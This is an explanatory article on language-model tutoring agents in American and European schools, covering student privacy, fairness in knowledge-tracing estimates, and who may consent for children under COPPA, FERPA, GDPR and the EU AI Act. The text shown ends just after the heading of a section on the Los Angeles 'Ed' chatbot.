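# Language-model agents in classrooms: student privacy, fairness between learners, and consent

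## What language-model agents do in classrooms and the ethical questions they raise

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies have built these models into school software. Some products talk with students about their work; others draft lesson plans, comment on essays or write reports for teachers. A language-model agent also keeps track of a situation, chooses its next step and acts through other software, with little step-by-step direction from a person. In a classroom, it might follow one student's work for months, decide when to step in, and message the teacher.

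*A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) describes decades of research on virtual characters that help people learn. Most of these characters followed fixed rules and could manage only limited dialogue. Language-model tutors can reply fluently to anything a child types, which makes them more useful. They can also collect far more about a child than a multiple-choice program that stores ticked boxes, because a conversation can reveal the child's reasoning, mood and home life. The ethical disputes concern what a system may store about a child, whether it serves every student equally well, and who can consent on behalf of children who are legally required to attend school.

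### One homework session

Dani, an invented student, is thirteen and in eighth grade at an American public school. Dani's family speaks Spanish at home, and the school listed Dani as an English learner until last spring. At 9:40 p.m., Dani logs in to work on a math problem. A bike shop charges $8 plus $3 an hour, and Dani has to write an equation for the cost and explain what each number means.

The agent starts by loading the assignment and Dani's learner record, the stored information the system uses to adapt to a student. The record holds past answers, old conversations, an English-learner label that nobody has removed, and an estimated 60% chance that Dani has mastered linear equations. Once Dani logs in, the system also records the time, the device and the length of each pause. The vendor typically keeps all this on servers it controls, under a contract with the school district. Software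 selects which parts of the record are relevant tonight, with no person involved.

Dani types y = 8x + 3, with the two numbers swapped. The agent could give the answer, work through a similar problem or ask a question. It asks what the bike would cost for zero hours, using very short sentences because of the old label. No person chose the hint or the short sentences. Dani replies that it's hard to think because Mom and Dad are fighting again, then spots the mistake and fixes it. The log now contains a wrong answer, a hint, a corrected answer and a fact about Dani's family. More than one company may have it, because vendors often rent the model from a larger firm. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed staff at six education companies, three of whom described the trouble of depending on models that OpenAI and a few other firms own.

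Dani then explains the two numbers in writing. The agent praises the maths and corrects one phrase but does not ask for a fuller reason. That omission is a decision about how much to expect of Dani, and it goes into the record as "explanation: satisfactory".

Next the agent updates its estimate. Many tutoring systems do this by knowledge tracing, a method that the psychologists Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. Let p be the estimate before the answer, s the chance that a student who has the skill slips anyway, and g the chance that a student without it guesses right. After a wrong answer the estimate becomes

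p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − g))

With p = 0.60, s = 0.10 and g = 0.20, the estimate is 0.06 / 0.38, or about 0.16. The system then adds a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 here, to account for whatever Dani learned from the attempt, which gives 0.24. If the system gives no credit for an answer that follows a hint, one mistake has lowered its estimate for Dani from 60% to 24%.

The vendor set the slip and guess rates, s and g, long before, probably as averages over many students. But Dani may understand linear equations and have misread the English of the word problem. If students like Dani slip 40% of the time on such wording, the same calculation gives a 49% chance that Dani understands the material. A formula that uses the same rates for everyone can therefore underrate children whose mistakes have other causes. Language models also add written notes to a student's record. Dani's might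 read "loses focus in the evening; stress at home".

Finally, the agent alerts the teacher. The vendor has set the alert threshold at 30%, so the next morning the teacher's screen lists Dani as at risk in linear equations. The teacher has 130 students and looks at the flagged ones first. A classmate who copied every answer from a friend is not flagged. The vendor stores the alert, and if the district exports it, the school's files will contain it too. Next year's teacher may find it there without the conversation that prompted it.

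*LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a survey with five of its eleven authors at the tutoring company Squirrel Ai Learning. It names memory, tool use and planning among the agents' core abilities, and describes a "student profile" that the agent keeps updating and uses to set content, pace and feedback. Researchers have already built each part of this loop. Some of the systems in the survey record much more than right and wrong answers. One models a student's emotional state to adjust its tone, and another fits its tutoring to the student's personality traits.

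### Chatbots that reply and agents that watch

Most AI tools in schools do only part of what a language-model agent can do. Li and Zheng, who reviewed 52 studies from November 2022 to January 2025, distinguish reactive systems, which respond to a student's request, from proactive ones, which monitor the student and step in unasked. CodeAid, a reactive helper for programming students, responds when a student picks an option such as "Help Fix Code". Li and Zheng also distinguish standalone tools from those that connect to a school's other software. Iris, a programming tutor inside a course platform, can read the exercise, the student's code and the automatic test results before it gives a hint. Li and Zheng note that this access improves the hint but also creates the privacy problem.

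None of the surveys cited below counts chatbots and agents separately, so what schools mostly have in 2026 must be inferred from other sources. The label "agent" is little help, because Education Week (2026) applies it to tools that let teachers narrow the scope of the information involved, and such tools need not monitor anyone. OpenAI's product is closer to a true agent, but *Understanding Workspace Agents in K-12 education* (Gulezian, 2026) promotes it to educators, staff and administrators for repeated office work. Universities are piloting agents for advising and administration, and an Oracle executive quoted in *AI Agents in Education* (Sourwine, 2026) said that "we are in the earliest days".

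Agent-like functions are also reaching children through products that schools already own. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials*, a September 2026 scan of ten curriculum providers by a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, describes AI features that tutor students, adapt content, score work and recommend next steps. Apfel's *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* reports that only one of the ten vendors offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. Other tools flag struggling students or track attendance, according to Sequeira's *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (2026). Students probably deal mostly with chatbots that reply to them, while separate products do the watching, scoring and flagging. Few schools yet combine these functions as Dani's session does.

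### How many students and teachers use AI

The best evidence that AI use is growing among American students comes from RAND, which measured it twice in 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that between May and December the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school, as reported by K-12 Dive. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports from a nationally representative survey that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork. *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites a figure of four in five students from Stanford's AI Index. These surveys cover different ages and ask different questions, so the differences between their figures matter less than the direction.

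Teachers' use of AI seems to have levelled off. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that educators' use held steady over the year to November 2026. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports a Gallup finding that 59% of school educators used AI tools last year. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to Negative Effects on Students* gives a higher figure, 85% of teachers for 2024–25, but that seems to count use for any purpose. By the same measure, 86% of students had used AI, and only 50% had used it for school.

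School guidance on AI lags well behind its use. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports a survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. It found that 18% had formal guidance on AI from administrators and 34% had none at all. Semafor reports from the same poll that nearly seven in ten had no guidance on using AI for tutoring. Blocking AI has limited effect. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal one. Much of students' AI use therefore happens where no school contract applies, so even the strictest privacy terms a district can negotiate don't protect students there.

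### Privacy as a matter of setting

Dani freely typed the remark about the fight at home, so an account of privacy as secrecy does little to settle whether it was wrong for the remark to end up in a database. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, contextual integrity, in which each setting in life has its own expectations about who may pass on what to whom, and on what terms. To judge a flow of information, Nissenbaum asks whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what condition it is shared (in confidence, say, or by legal duty). A flow that breaks the setting's expectations is a violation on its face, even if the information was never secret.

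If Dani had said the same thing to a teacher after class, the teacher might have told the school counsellor, and most families would expect that. They would not expect a software company to store the remark, or next year's teacher to read "stress at home". Under Nissenbaum's account, then, one flow of the same information can be wrong and another required. Many teachers would want the remark to reach a counsellor. Harvey and colleagues found that educators' most pressing privacy worry was that a child might confide abuse to a chatbot and no adult who could help would hear of it.

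Nissenbaum's account is weaker when technology is new. People have no settled expectations about AI tutors, and if every school adopts them, storing everything may come to seem normal. Nissenbaum replies that a new practice must also be shown to serve the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one. In a school, those purposes are learning and trust between children and adults, so it is hard to defend keeping a record of a family quarrel to improve a product.

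Observing students can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) gave university students the opening of a story about a classroom where AI observes students and alerts the teacher, then analysed the 65 completed stories. Characters behaved differently when observed, which could make the system's readings less reliable. The stories reveal what students fear but cannot establish what they would do, a limit Han and colleagues accept. They add that the problems are probably worse in schools, where students are younger and attendance is often compulsory.

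### Fairness: the same help or the help each student needs

Personalisation means treating students differently, so different treatment can't be unfair in itself. If Dani had asked for shorter sentences, or had misread three long questions in a row, the short hint would be good teaching. The agent in the story instead used an out-of-date label. Adaptation becomes stereotyping when the system relies on what it associates with a group rather than on what this student has done. In practice, it helps to check whether the student's own work can overturn the guess, and whether the change lowers the goal or alters only the route to it. Shorter sentences pass the second check, but not asking Dani for a fuller explanation fails it, and Dani can't see the harm because the praise looks like success. Researchers have used essay feedback to test whether real models behave this way.

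Fairness can also mean either equal treatment or equal outcomes, and a system can provide one without the other. Equal treatment means that the system does the same for two students who differ only in, say, race or gender. Equal outcomes means that students from different groups end up learning about as much. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that San Francisco schools did not give Chinese-speaking students equality merely by teaching them in English with the same books and teachers as everyone else. The knowledge-tracing formula has the same flaw when it uses one slip rate for every student. A bias audit, which changes only a student's stated identity and checks whether the output changes, can catch unequal treatment but would not detect this flaw. Detecting it requires comparing how well the estimates fit different groups of real students, which means collecting data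 on language, race or disability. Privacy and fairness conflict here, and vendors have responded differently. In the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, one provider collected student data to verify that its tool helped all demographic groups equally, while two others limited their access to student data for fear of seeming "creepy".

### Consent, assent and the child's future

Consent is meaningful only when people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse without penalty. Dani can do neither very well. The homework is graded and school is compulsory, so the legal decision falls to adults, usually a parent and in some circumstances the school. Medical and social research also uses the idea of assent, which is a child's own agreement alongside the parent's permission. US federal rules on research with children generally require both, and do not count a child's failure to object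 as assent. American schools have no comparable general duty when they adopt software. There is still an ethical case for seeking Dani's assent, because a thirteen-year-old can understand "this program keeps what you type, and your teacher can read it" and, knowing that, might have left out the sentence about the fight.

Autonomy, the value behind consent, has two senses in education: a student's say over decisions that affect them, and their growing ability to think and work unaided. These can conflict. An agent that gives a student the answer on demand respects the student's choice but may weaken their maths. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb review the evidence on unaided ability and conclude that students often do better while they have AI help, but that the gains do not reliably last once the help is gone. The evidence is thin. A review they draw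 on found only 20 strong causal studies among more than 800 papers, and none tested a student-facing tool in an American school. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten middle and high school students told RAND that using AI for schoolwork is eroding their critical thinking.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the second sense a moral basis in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Feinberg argued that some rights are held in trust for a child until adulthood. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the right to choose by closing off options before the child grows up. One of Feinberg's cases concerned Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after eighth grade, Dani's grade. The argument applies to learner records because they influence decisions.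 If the label "at risk in linear equations", based on one evening when Dani was tired, keeps Dani out of algebra next year, it narrows what Dani can study later.

Critics of Feinberg, including the philosopher Claudia Mills, object that every upbringing rules out some options in order to open others, so no child can have a fully open future. The objection is sound against the strongest reading of Feinberg, and teachers' own judgements rule out options too. But a weaker reading is enough to support the view that labels that steer a child's schooling should expire, and that the child and family should be able to see and challenge them.

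The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, with those views given weight according to the child's age and maturity (Article 12). This right to be heard doesn't let a child veto a decision. The convention also protects children against arbitrary interference with their privacy (Article 16). The United Kingdom and every EU country have ratified it, but the United States has only signed it, so an American student can't rely on it in court.

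### What vendors and teachers worry about

Harvey and colleagues wanted to know which of these harms concern the people who provide and use the tools. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they held 29 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Six were with staff at six different education-technology companies, half of them non-profit, each with a product reported to have at least 10,000 active student users. The other 23 were with educators: twelve teachers, six instructional support staff, two guidance counsellors, two administrators and one who gave no role. The researchers first asked an open question about concerns, then prompted for harms from the general literature on language models, such as toxic content and privacy violations, so that they could separate what people raised unprompted from what they agreed to when asked.

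All six companies were working to reduce harms visible in the model's output: toxic or biased text, leaks of personal information, and false statements. They used automatic filters, human moderators and limits on what the model could do. Most had not explored harms that arise when people use the tools, though almost all raised the need to measure whether their tools help students learn. They had no agreed way to measure this.

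Educators noticed the output harms too, and felt able to handle most of them by checking material before students saw it or by turning a biased answer into a lesson. They could not handle the slower harms that appeared only when the tools were in use. They feared that students would lose critical thinking and the habit of working with other people, that vetting the tools would take up teachers' time, that districts would buy software without asking them, and that richer districts would get the better products. Neither group reported any remedy for the added workload or the unequal access to better products.

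The sample limits how far Harvey and colleagues' findings generalize. They recruited at first through their own professional networks, 14 of the 23 educators already held a positive view of language models, and 27 of the 29 interviewees worked in the United States. One of the three researchers also held a post at an education start-up. No educator raised privacy unprompted until the sixth educator interview, or toxic and biased content until the eighteenth. Teachers may consider these problems less serious, but it is at least as likely that they rarely notice them, since they cannot see what happens on a vendor's servers and a biased hint looks ordinary to anyone who reads only one student's screen.

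The educators were also confident because they could step in between the student and the software. They worried more when they imagined cases where they could not, and one said it was hard enough to avoid such mistakes personally without having to plan for a program that makes them. Dani's hint at 9:40 p.m. is a case where the teacher cannot step in, because the teacher is not there to check it.

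## Who may consent for a child: the law in the United States and Europe

The main American law on children's online data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, protects only children under 13, so it does not cover Dani, who is thirteen. Suppose instead that a school gives a class of twelve-year-olds the same tutor, and that they can also talk to it aloud. The vendor stores the conversations and the voice recordings, and parents have signed only the usual forms at the start of the year. An American district can probably do this lawfully, and so can a European school if it can show that it needs the data. Neither has to get the children's agreement.

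### COPPA, and the school that signs for parents

COPPA imposes duties on companies but not on schools. A commercial online service for children must obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the US government's continuously updated text of the regulation, defines this as any reasonable effort, given the technology available, to make sure that a parent receives notice of what the company does with the data and authorises it. A parent can sign a form, use a payment card, phone trained staff, or send photo ID for the company to match against a picture of the parent's face. If the company doesn't disclose the data to anyone else, a reply to an email or text message is enough, provided the company then confirms the consent. Most non-profit vendors are exempt, and three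 of the six companies that Harvey and colleagues interviewed were non-profit.

Nearly everything in the tutor's log is personal information under the rule, including the child's name and recordings of the child's voice. Information about the child or the parents also counts once the company links it to an identifier such as a login, so a remark about a family quarrel is covered. A company may record a child's voice without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately. This exception doesn't cover a tutor that keeps its recordings.

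Vendors that sell to schools usually get consent from the school. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, accepted this when it first issued the rule in 1999. According to the FTC, a company that has told the school what it collects, uses and discloses can presume that the school has obtained the parents' consent. The company doesn't have to check, even though the school may never have asked them.

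A school's authorisation covers only data that the company collects for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. The district can therefore authorise the tutor to record these twelve-year-olds in order to teach them, but it can't authorise the vendor to sell the recordings. The law firm Taft, in *Simplifying Classroom Consent*, advises vendors to get authorisation from the school or district, not from individual teachers. Even after the school has agreed, parents have the right to see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection, according to Crowell's *Revised COPPA FAQs Clarify When Schools May Consent to Student Data Collection*, a law firm's summary of older FTC guidance.

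Schools' authority to consent on parents' behalf under COPPA has a weak legal footing. The FTC's best-known guidance on it is a list of frequently asked questions. *Complying with COPPA* (2015), an earlier edition of that list, carries a notice that it represents staff views and does not bind the Commission. In January 2024 the FTC proposed to write school authorisation into the regulation. It dropped the proposal a year later to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education had announced to its own student-privacy regulations. The FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

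Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has questioned whether schools can consent for parents under COPPA. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he found nothing in the law's text that limits parents' right to notice and consent when their children are online at school. He added that COPPA may even override state laws that let schools decide for parents. He reserved final judgement and the statement left the FTC's guidance in place, so a vendor can still rely on a school's consent, but that permission could end without Congress amending the law.

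Courts have mostly not helped parents who object. When New Mexico sued Google over its school products, the judge said that direct parental consent "might be preferred in a perfect world" but that the law requires only a reasonable effort, according to Claims Journal (2020). COPPA gives parents no right to sue, so they bring cases under wiretapping, consumer-protection and privacy law. One, against the testing company Renaissance Learning, failed in February 2026 because the parents had not adequately pleaded their claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026).

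### What the FTC changed in 2025

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the first major amendments to the rule since 2013. They took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

The list of personal information now includes biometric identifiers, which are bodily measurements that software can use to recognise someone. One example is a voiceprint, a numerical template of how a person sounds. The FTC had proposed the broader phrase "data derived from voice data" but withdrew it after companies objected that some of this data cannot identify anyone. A score for how hesitant a child sounds is therefore not in itself a biometric identifier, but it may still count as information about the child if the vendor stores it under the child's name.

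It is also unclear whether COPPA covers all inferences about a child, which make up much of a learner record. Consumer advocates wanted the rule to cover them expressly. The FTC replied that COPPA regulates what companies collect from a child, so it does not cover inferences drawn from other sources. The agency did not say plainly whether COPPA covers inferences that a vendor draws from the child's own answers, such as "loses focus in the evening".

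Companies must now get separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC treats a disclosure as integral when the company needs it to provide what the consumer asked for. It stated that disclosing children's data for advertising, in exchange for payment, or to train or develop AI is not integral.

When a tutor runs on another company's model, the rule does not count that company as a third party if it only generates replies, because it is then supporting the service. If the company also keeps the conversations to train its next model, it becomes a third party, and parents must consent separately to that disclosure. The vendor may not deny a child access to the tutor because a parent refused this second consent.

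The FTC's statement on AI training covers only data that one company passes to another, so it does not apply to a vendor that trains its own model on its own students' conversations. The vendor must still describe this use in its notice and, if it relies on a school's authorisation, show that the training serves an educational purpose. Vendors will say that a better tutor is an educational purpose, and the amended rule does not settle whether they are right.

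The amendments also forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Each company must publish a policy stating its purposes, its business need for the data and a date or period for deletion. The FTC set no maximum, so in practice the vendor chooses the period and then has to keep to it. The FTC also confirmed that a company may list product improvement among its purposes. McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, a law firm's commentary, notes Ferguson's complaint that the rule leaves "indefinitely" undefined, and says the FTC may revisit both this requirement and the one on third-party consent. For now, the agency promises to enforce both. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026) reports that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador described the Commission as "willing and eager" to do so.

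An older section of the rule may protect the twelve-year-olds better than any of this. It bars a company from making a child's participation in an activity depend on giving more personal information than the activity reasonably requires. The FTC restated in 2025 that this limit applies even if a parent has consented to more, and none of the public comments it received disagreed. If the tutor can turn a child's speech into text and then delete the recording, the vendor would struggle to show that a maths lesson requires keeping the child's voice.

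### FERPA and the vendor as a "school official"

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive federal money. These schools generally need a parent's written consent before they give anyone outside the school identifiable information from a student's education records. FERPA lets "school officials", such as teachers and counsellors, see records without that consent when they have a legitimate educational interest in them.

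Since 2008, the Department of Education's regulations have let schools treat an outside contractor as a school official if the contractor does a job the school would otherwise use its own employees for, and if the school directly controls how the contractor uses and maintains student records. The contractor may use the information only for the purpose for which the school shared it, and may not pass it on without permission. The school must also tell parents, in an annual notice, whom it counts as a school official and what it counts as a legitimate interest.

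Once the tutor's vendor meets these conditions by contract, the district can send it the class list, past grades and special-education status without asking parents. FERPA lets families opt out of the release of "directory information", such as a name in the yearbook, but not out of the school-official exception. The most important condition is direct control, and a district that cannot inspect the vendor's servers exercises that control mainly through the contract. Contract terms therefore matter a great deal, and some now go beyond the legal minimum, as in the privacy standard that Microsoft and Anthropic signed with a teachers' union.

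FERPA also lets schools release records without consent once they have removed everything that could identify the student. This is fairly easy for a column of test scores but much harder for a recorded conversation, in which the child's voice or a story about home may alone be enough for a classmate to recognize the speaker.

Parents may inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Until then, they can conflict with the child's privacy. If the district counts the tutor's logs as education records, a parent could read what a twelve-year-old told the tutor about that parent.

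The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that FERPA gives individuals no right to sue, so a parent can only complain to the Department of Education, whose ultimate sanction is to withdraw federal funding. In its lawsuit against the department, the State of California (2026) alleges that officials threatened to cut off $4.9 billion a year in a dispute over notifying parents. A penalty of that size can frighten a state, but the department seems very unlikely to impose it because one district signed a careless contract with a tutoring company.

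### Why European schools rarely rely on consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires every organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of six legal bases, and public schools seldom choose it for ordinary teaching. People must give consent freely, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. People may also withdraw consent at any time, which would be awkward for a school that needs to keep attendance records and marks.

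In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to take attendance for 22 students. The board argued that it had consent, but the authority found that the students could not consent freely because they depended on the school. Schools can still rely on consent in some cases. The EU's data protection board gives the example of a public school that asks to print students' photographs in a magazine. Students can freely agree to that, as long as those who refuse lose nothing.

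Schools usually rely on "public task" to process data for teaching itself. This legal basis allows the processing that an official function requires. National law must establish the task, and the school may use only the data it needs. The tutor's vendor acts as a processor, a company that may handle the data only on the school's instructions. If the vendor wants to turn the recordings into voiceprints that identify each child, the school needs a much stronger justification, because the GDPR treats voiceprints as a special category of data, like data about health and religion.

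A Danish case shows how public task, as a legal basis for using data, can limit a vendor even when no one has asked for consent. In January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to bring their use of Google's school products into line with the law. The municipalities could share students' data with Google so that it could run and secure the service, but the legislation on schools did not clearly authorize them to share it so that Google could improve its products. The FTC's statement on AI training protects American children from a similar use of their data, but a parent can consent to that use. In Denmark, only a different arrangement with Google or a new law could have solved the problem.

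Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The tutor's choice of the next hint would not qualify. Software that moved a child into a lower maths set probably would, even if a teacher clicked "approve", because the person involved must have real influence over the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A school that placed students straight from a vendor's risk score would be in a similar position. Article 22 allows exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by national law, but according to the GDPR's preamble such decisions should not concern children. Britain kept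 the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament loosened the British version of Article 22 in 2025.

### The EU's AI Act: a ban in force and a set of duties postponed

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. An AI tutor that detects stress in a child's voice is therefore illegal in a European classroom. The ban does not cover an AI tutor that processes the written message "Mom and Dad are fighting again" and saves the note "stress at home", although the GDPR still applies to the note. The note is arguably more intrusive than detecting stress in the child's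 voice, since it records what is wrong as well as how the child feels.

The AI Act also classes four uses in education as "high-risk": deciding admission or assigning students to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes counts even when the system uses the results only to steer the student's learning, so the category would normally include a tutor that estimates mastery and picks the next task. Vendors of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Schools must assign competent people to oversee the systems, and must tell students when a system helps to make decisions about them.

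None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for uses in education is 2 December 2027, with a grace period for some systems that are on the market before then, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For the rest of this school year and the start of the next, European students will therefore be covered by the emotion ban and the GDPR but not by these duties.

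### Whether anyone has to ask the student

Under COPPA, a company asks the parent for consent or relies on the school's, and the child's own wishes have no legal effect. FERPA gives students the right to consent only when they turn 18 or enter college. The AI Act will require schools to inform students but not to get their consent.

Only the GDPR lets a minor give legally effective consent. When an online service is offered directly to children and relies on consent, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. A twelve-year-old is too young to do so anywhere in the EU, and a school relying on public task would not ask for the child's consent. The GDPR also gives European students two protections that American students lack: the school must explain what it does with their data in language a child can understand, and anyone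 may object to processing that rests on public task, after which the school must show compelling reasons to continue.

### Parents, schools or fixed limits

These laws reflect a disagreement about who should decide. Some people want parents to decide, and others want schools to. A third group wants the law to limit what vendors may do regardless of who consents, arguing that people cannot consent very freely when children must attend school.

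The argument for letting parents decide is that they know the child, live with the results and have no stake in the product's success. In August 2026 seven families began a lawsuit that will test how far American law supports them. They sued the Lower Merion school district, near Philadelphia, after it repealed a policy that had let them opt out of school devices. Walsh (2026), in *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech*, reports that they rely on the constitutional right of parents to direct their children's upbringing, which the Supreme Court has recognised since the 1920s. The families say they are challenging only how the curriculum is delivered. In 2025 the Court ruled that parents may withdraw children from lessons using LGBTQ-themed storybooks that conflict with their religion, but Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor who sympathises with the families, told Walsh that their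 claim goes a step or two beyond anything the Court has accepted.

The usual objection to relying on parental consent is that parents cannot handle the task. The Public Interest Privacy Center (PIPC), an American non-profit, supports school authorisation. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, PIPC (2025) warns that moving away from it would leave parents to evaluate complicated risks and might lead teachers to give up on software altogether. If each child needed a signed form, the children left out would probably include many whose parents work nights or read little English, and those children may be the ones who most need a tutor at home. A parent's right to refuse may also have little practical value, because COPPA allows a company to end the service for a child whose parents withdraw consent or have the data deleted.

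A school district, by contrast, can hire a lawyer, negotiate changes to a contract and hold the vendor to them on behalf of thousands of children. It already chooses textbooks and teachers without each parent's consent. David Rubin, whose firm represents 115 New Jersey school districts, told Walsh that board members answer to voters for such decisions, and that courts will probably uphold a policy that rationally serves a legitimate purpose. Rubin's client districts don't offer broad opt-outs from technology, partly because teachers would have to prepare separate work for students who opted out.

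But a school is the vendor's customer and is itself asking for the data, so when it authorises collection "for parents", it is approving its own plan. Educators told Harvey and colleagues that districts buy software without consulting even the teachers, so the parents' supposed agent may know little about what parents, teachers or students want.

The learning company IXL had school districts state in its contract that they had authority to consent for the parents of children under 13. When parents sued, alleging that IXL had collected and sold their children's data, the company argued that the districts, as the parents' agents, had also accepted a clause sending disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The FTC (2024) filed a brief against that reading of COPPA, and the trial judge in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* found nothing in COPPA that makes districts the parents' agents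 when they sign contracts with vendors.

The appeal in April 2026 went less well for the parents. According to *Ninth Circuit Makes Arbitration Easier*, by the law firm Miller Nash, the appeals court agreed that the contract had not made the districts the parents' agents. But it found that the parents might have accepted IXL's terms themselves, by knowing about them and letting their children keep using the software. The parents replied that the schools required its use. The court put the burden on them to prove that their acceptance was involuntary, and sent the case back for a trial on that question. The decision is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, and it concerns arbitration, not data collection. It still illustrates the problem with consent in compulsory schooling, because a parent whose child had to use a program for schoolwork may have to prove in court that there was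 no real choice.

That problem is the main argument for fixed limits, which protect the child whose parents never opened the email as well as the child whose parents are lawyers. Such limits already exist in COPPA's ban on collecting more than an activity requires and in state laws. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, passed in 2014, forbids vendors to sell school students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles for purposes unrelated to school. It covers students through high school, so it would protect Dani where COPPA does not. *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, proposes a bargain in which a statute would drop individual parental consent and vendors would accept strict minimum duties. Goldman thinks Congress would never pass it but some states might.

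Fixed limits depend on their wording and enforcement. "Reasonably necessary" is harder to apply to a tutor than to a quiz, because almost any fact about a child might help a tutor personalise a lesson. The California law lets vendors use student information to develop and improve their products, which the Danish authority found unauthorised. The FTC and state attorneys general can both enforce COPPA, as New Mexico tried to do against Google, but only the Department of Education enforces FERPA, and parents can't sue under either law.

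### Three uses of one recording

The best answer may differ according to what the school or the vendor wants to do with the twelve-year-olds' conversations.

A tutor that continues Monday's lesson on Tuesday has to store Monday's conversation. Asking each parent to consent to this storage would add little, because a parent who refused it would also be refusing the tutor. A decision by the school, together with a fixed deletion date, protects children better than a consent form would, and protects all of them equally.

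Suppose the vendor wants to keep the recordings to train its speech-recognition model. A child loses nothing by refusing, so consent can be genuine here, as with the photographs in the school magazine. An outright ban could leave Dani's classmates with a tutor that keeps mishearing them, though it would not harm the class at first. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with children than with adults, and more with some accents than others, and vendors need recordings of such speakers to correct that. An opt-in that the school keeps separate from its enrolment forms, and that needs the child's agreement as well as the parent's, would provide some of those recordings without taking them from children who object. The sample would be biased, since the families who agree will differ from those who don't, but that is easier to remedy than taking recordings without consent, because the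 vendor can pay for better recordings and the children cannot take theirs back.

Limits on data collection cannot settle whether a school should require the tutor at all. Several of the Lower Merion parents' complaints concern distraction, screen time and family values, and would remain even if the devices collected nothing. Some districts, including New York and Los Angeles in 2026, have responded to such worries by refusing student AI for everyone. If a district does use it, an opt-out is meaningful only if the children who opt out get teaching of equal quality. Lower Merion managed this at least once under its old policy. Yair Lev, the lead plaintiff, said in a court declaration that his son got hard maths problems to do by hand while classmates used iPads, and that this was the boy's favourite part of the day. Lev gave the court his son's opinion, but no American privacy law would have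 required the school to ask the boy.

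## Ed, the Los Angeles schools chatbot that failed

When a school district consents on parents' behalf, families depend on how well it chose the vendor. In June 2023 the board of Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, approved a contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build a chatbot that would answer students' and parents' questions from the district's own records. The district launched the chatbot, named Ed, in March 2024 and switched it off that summer.

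### What Los Angeles promised

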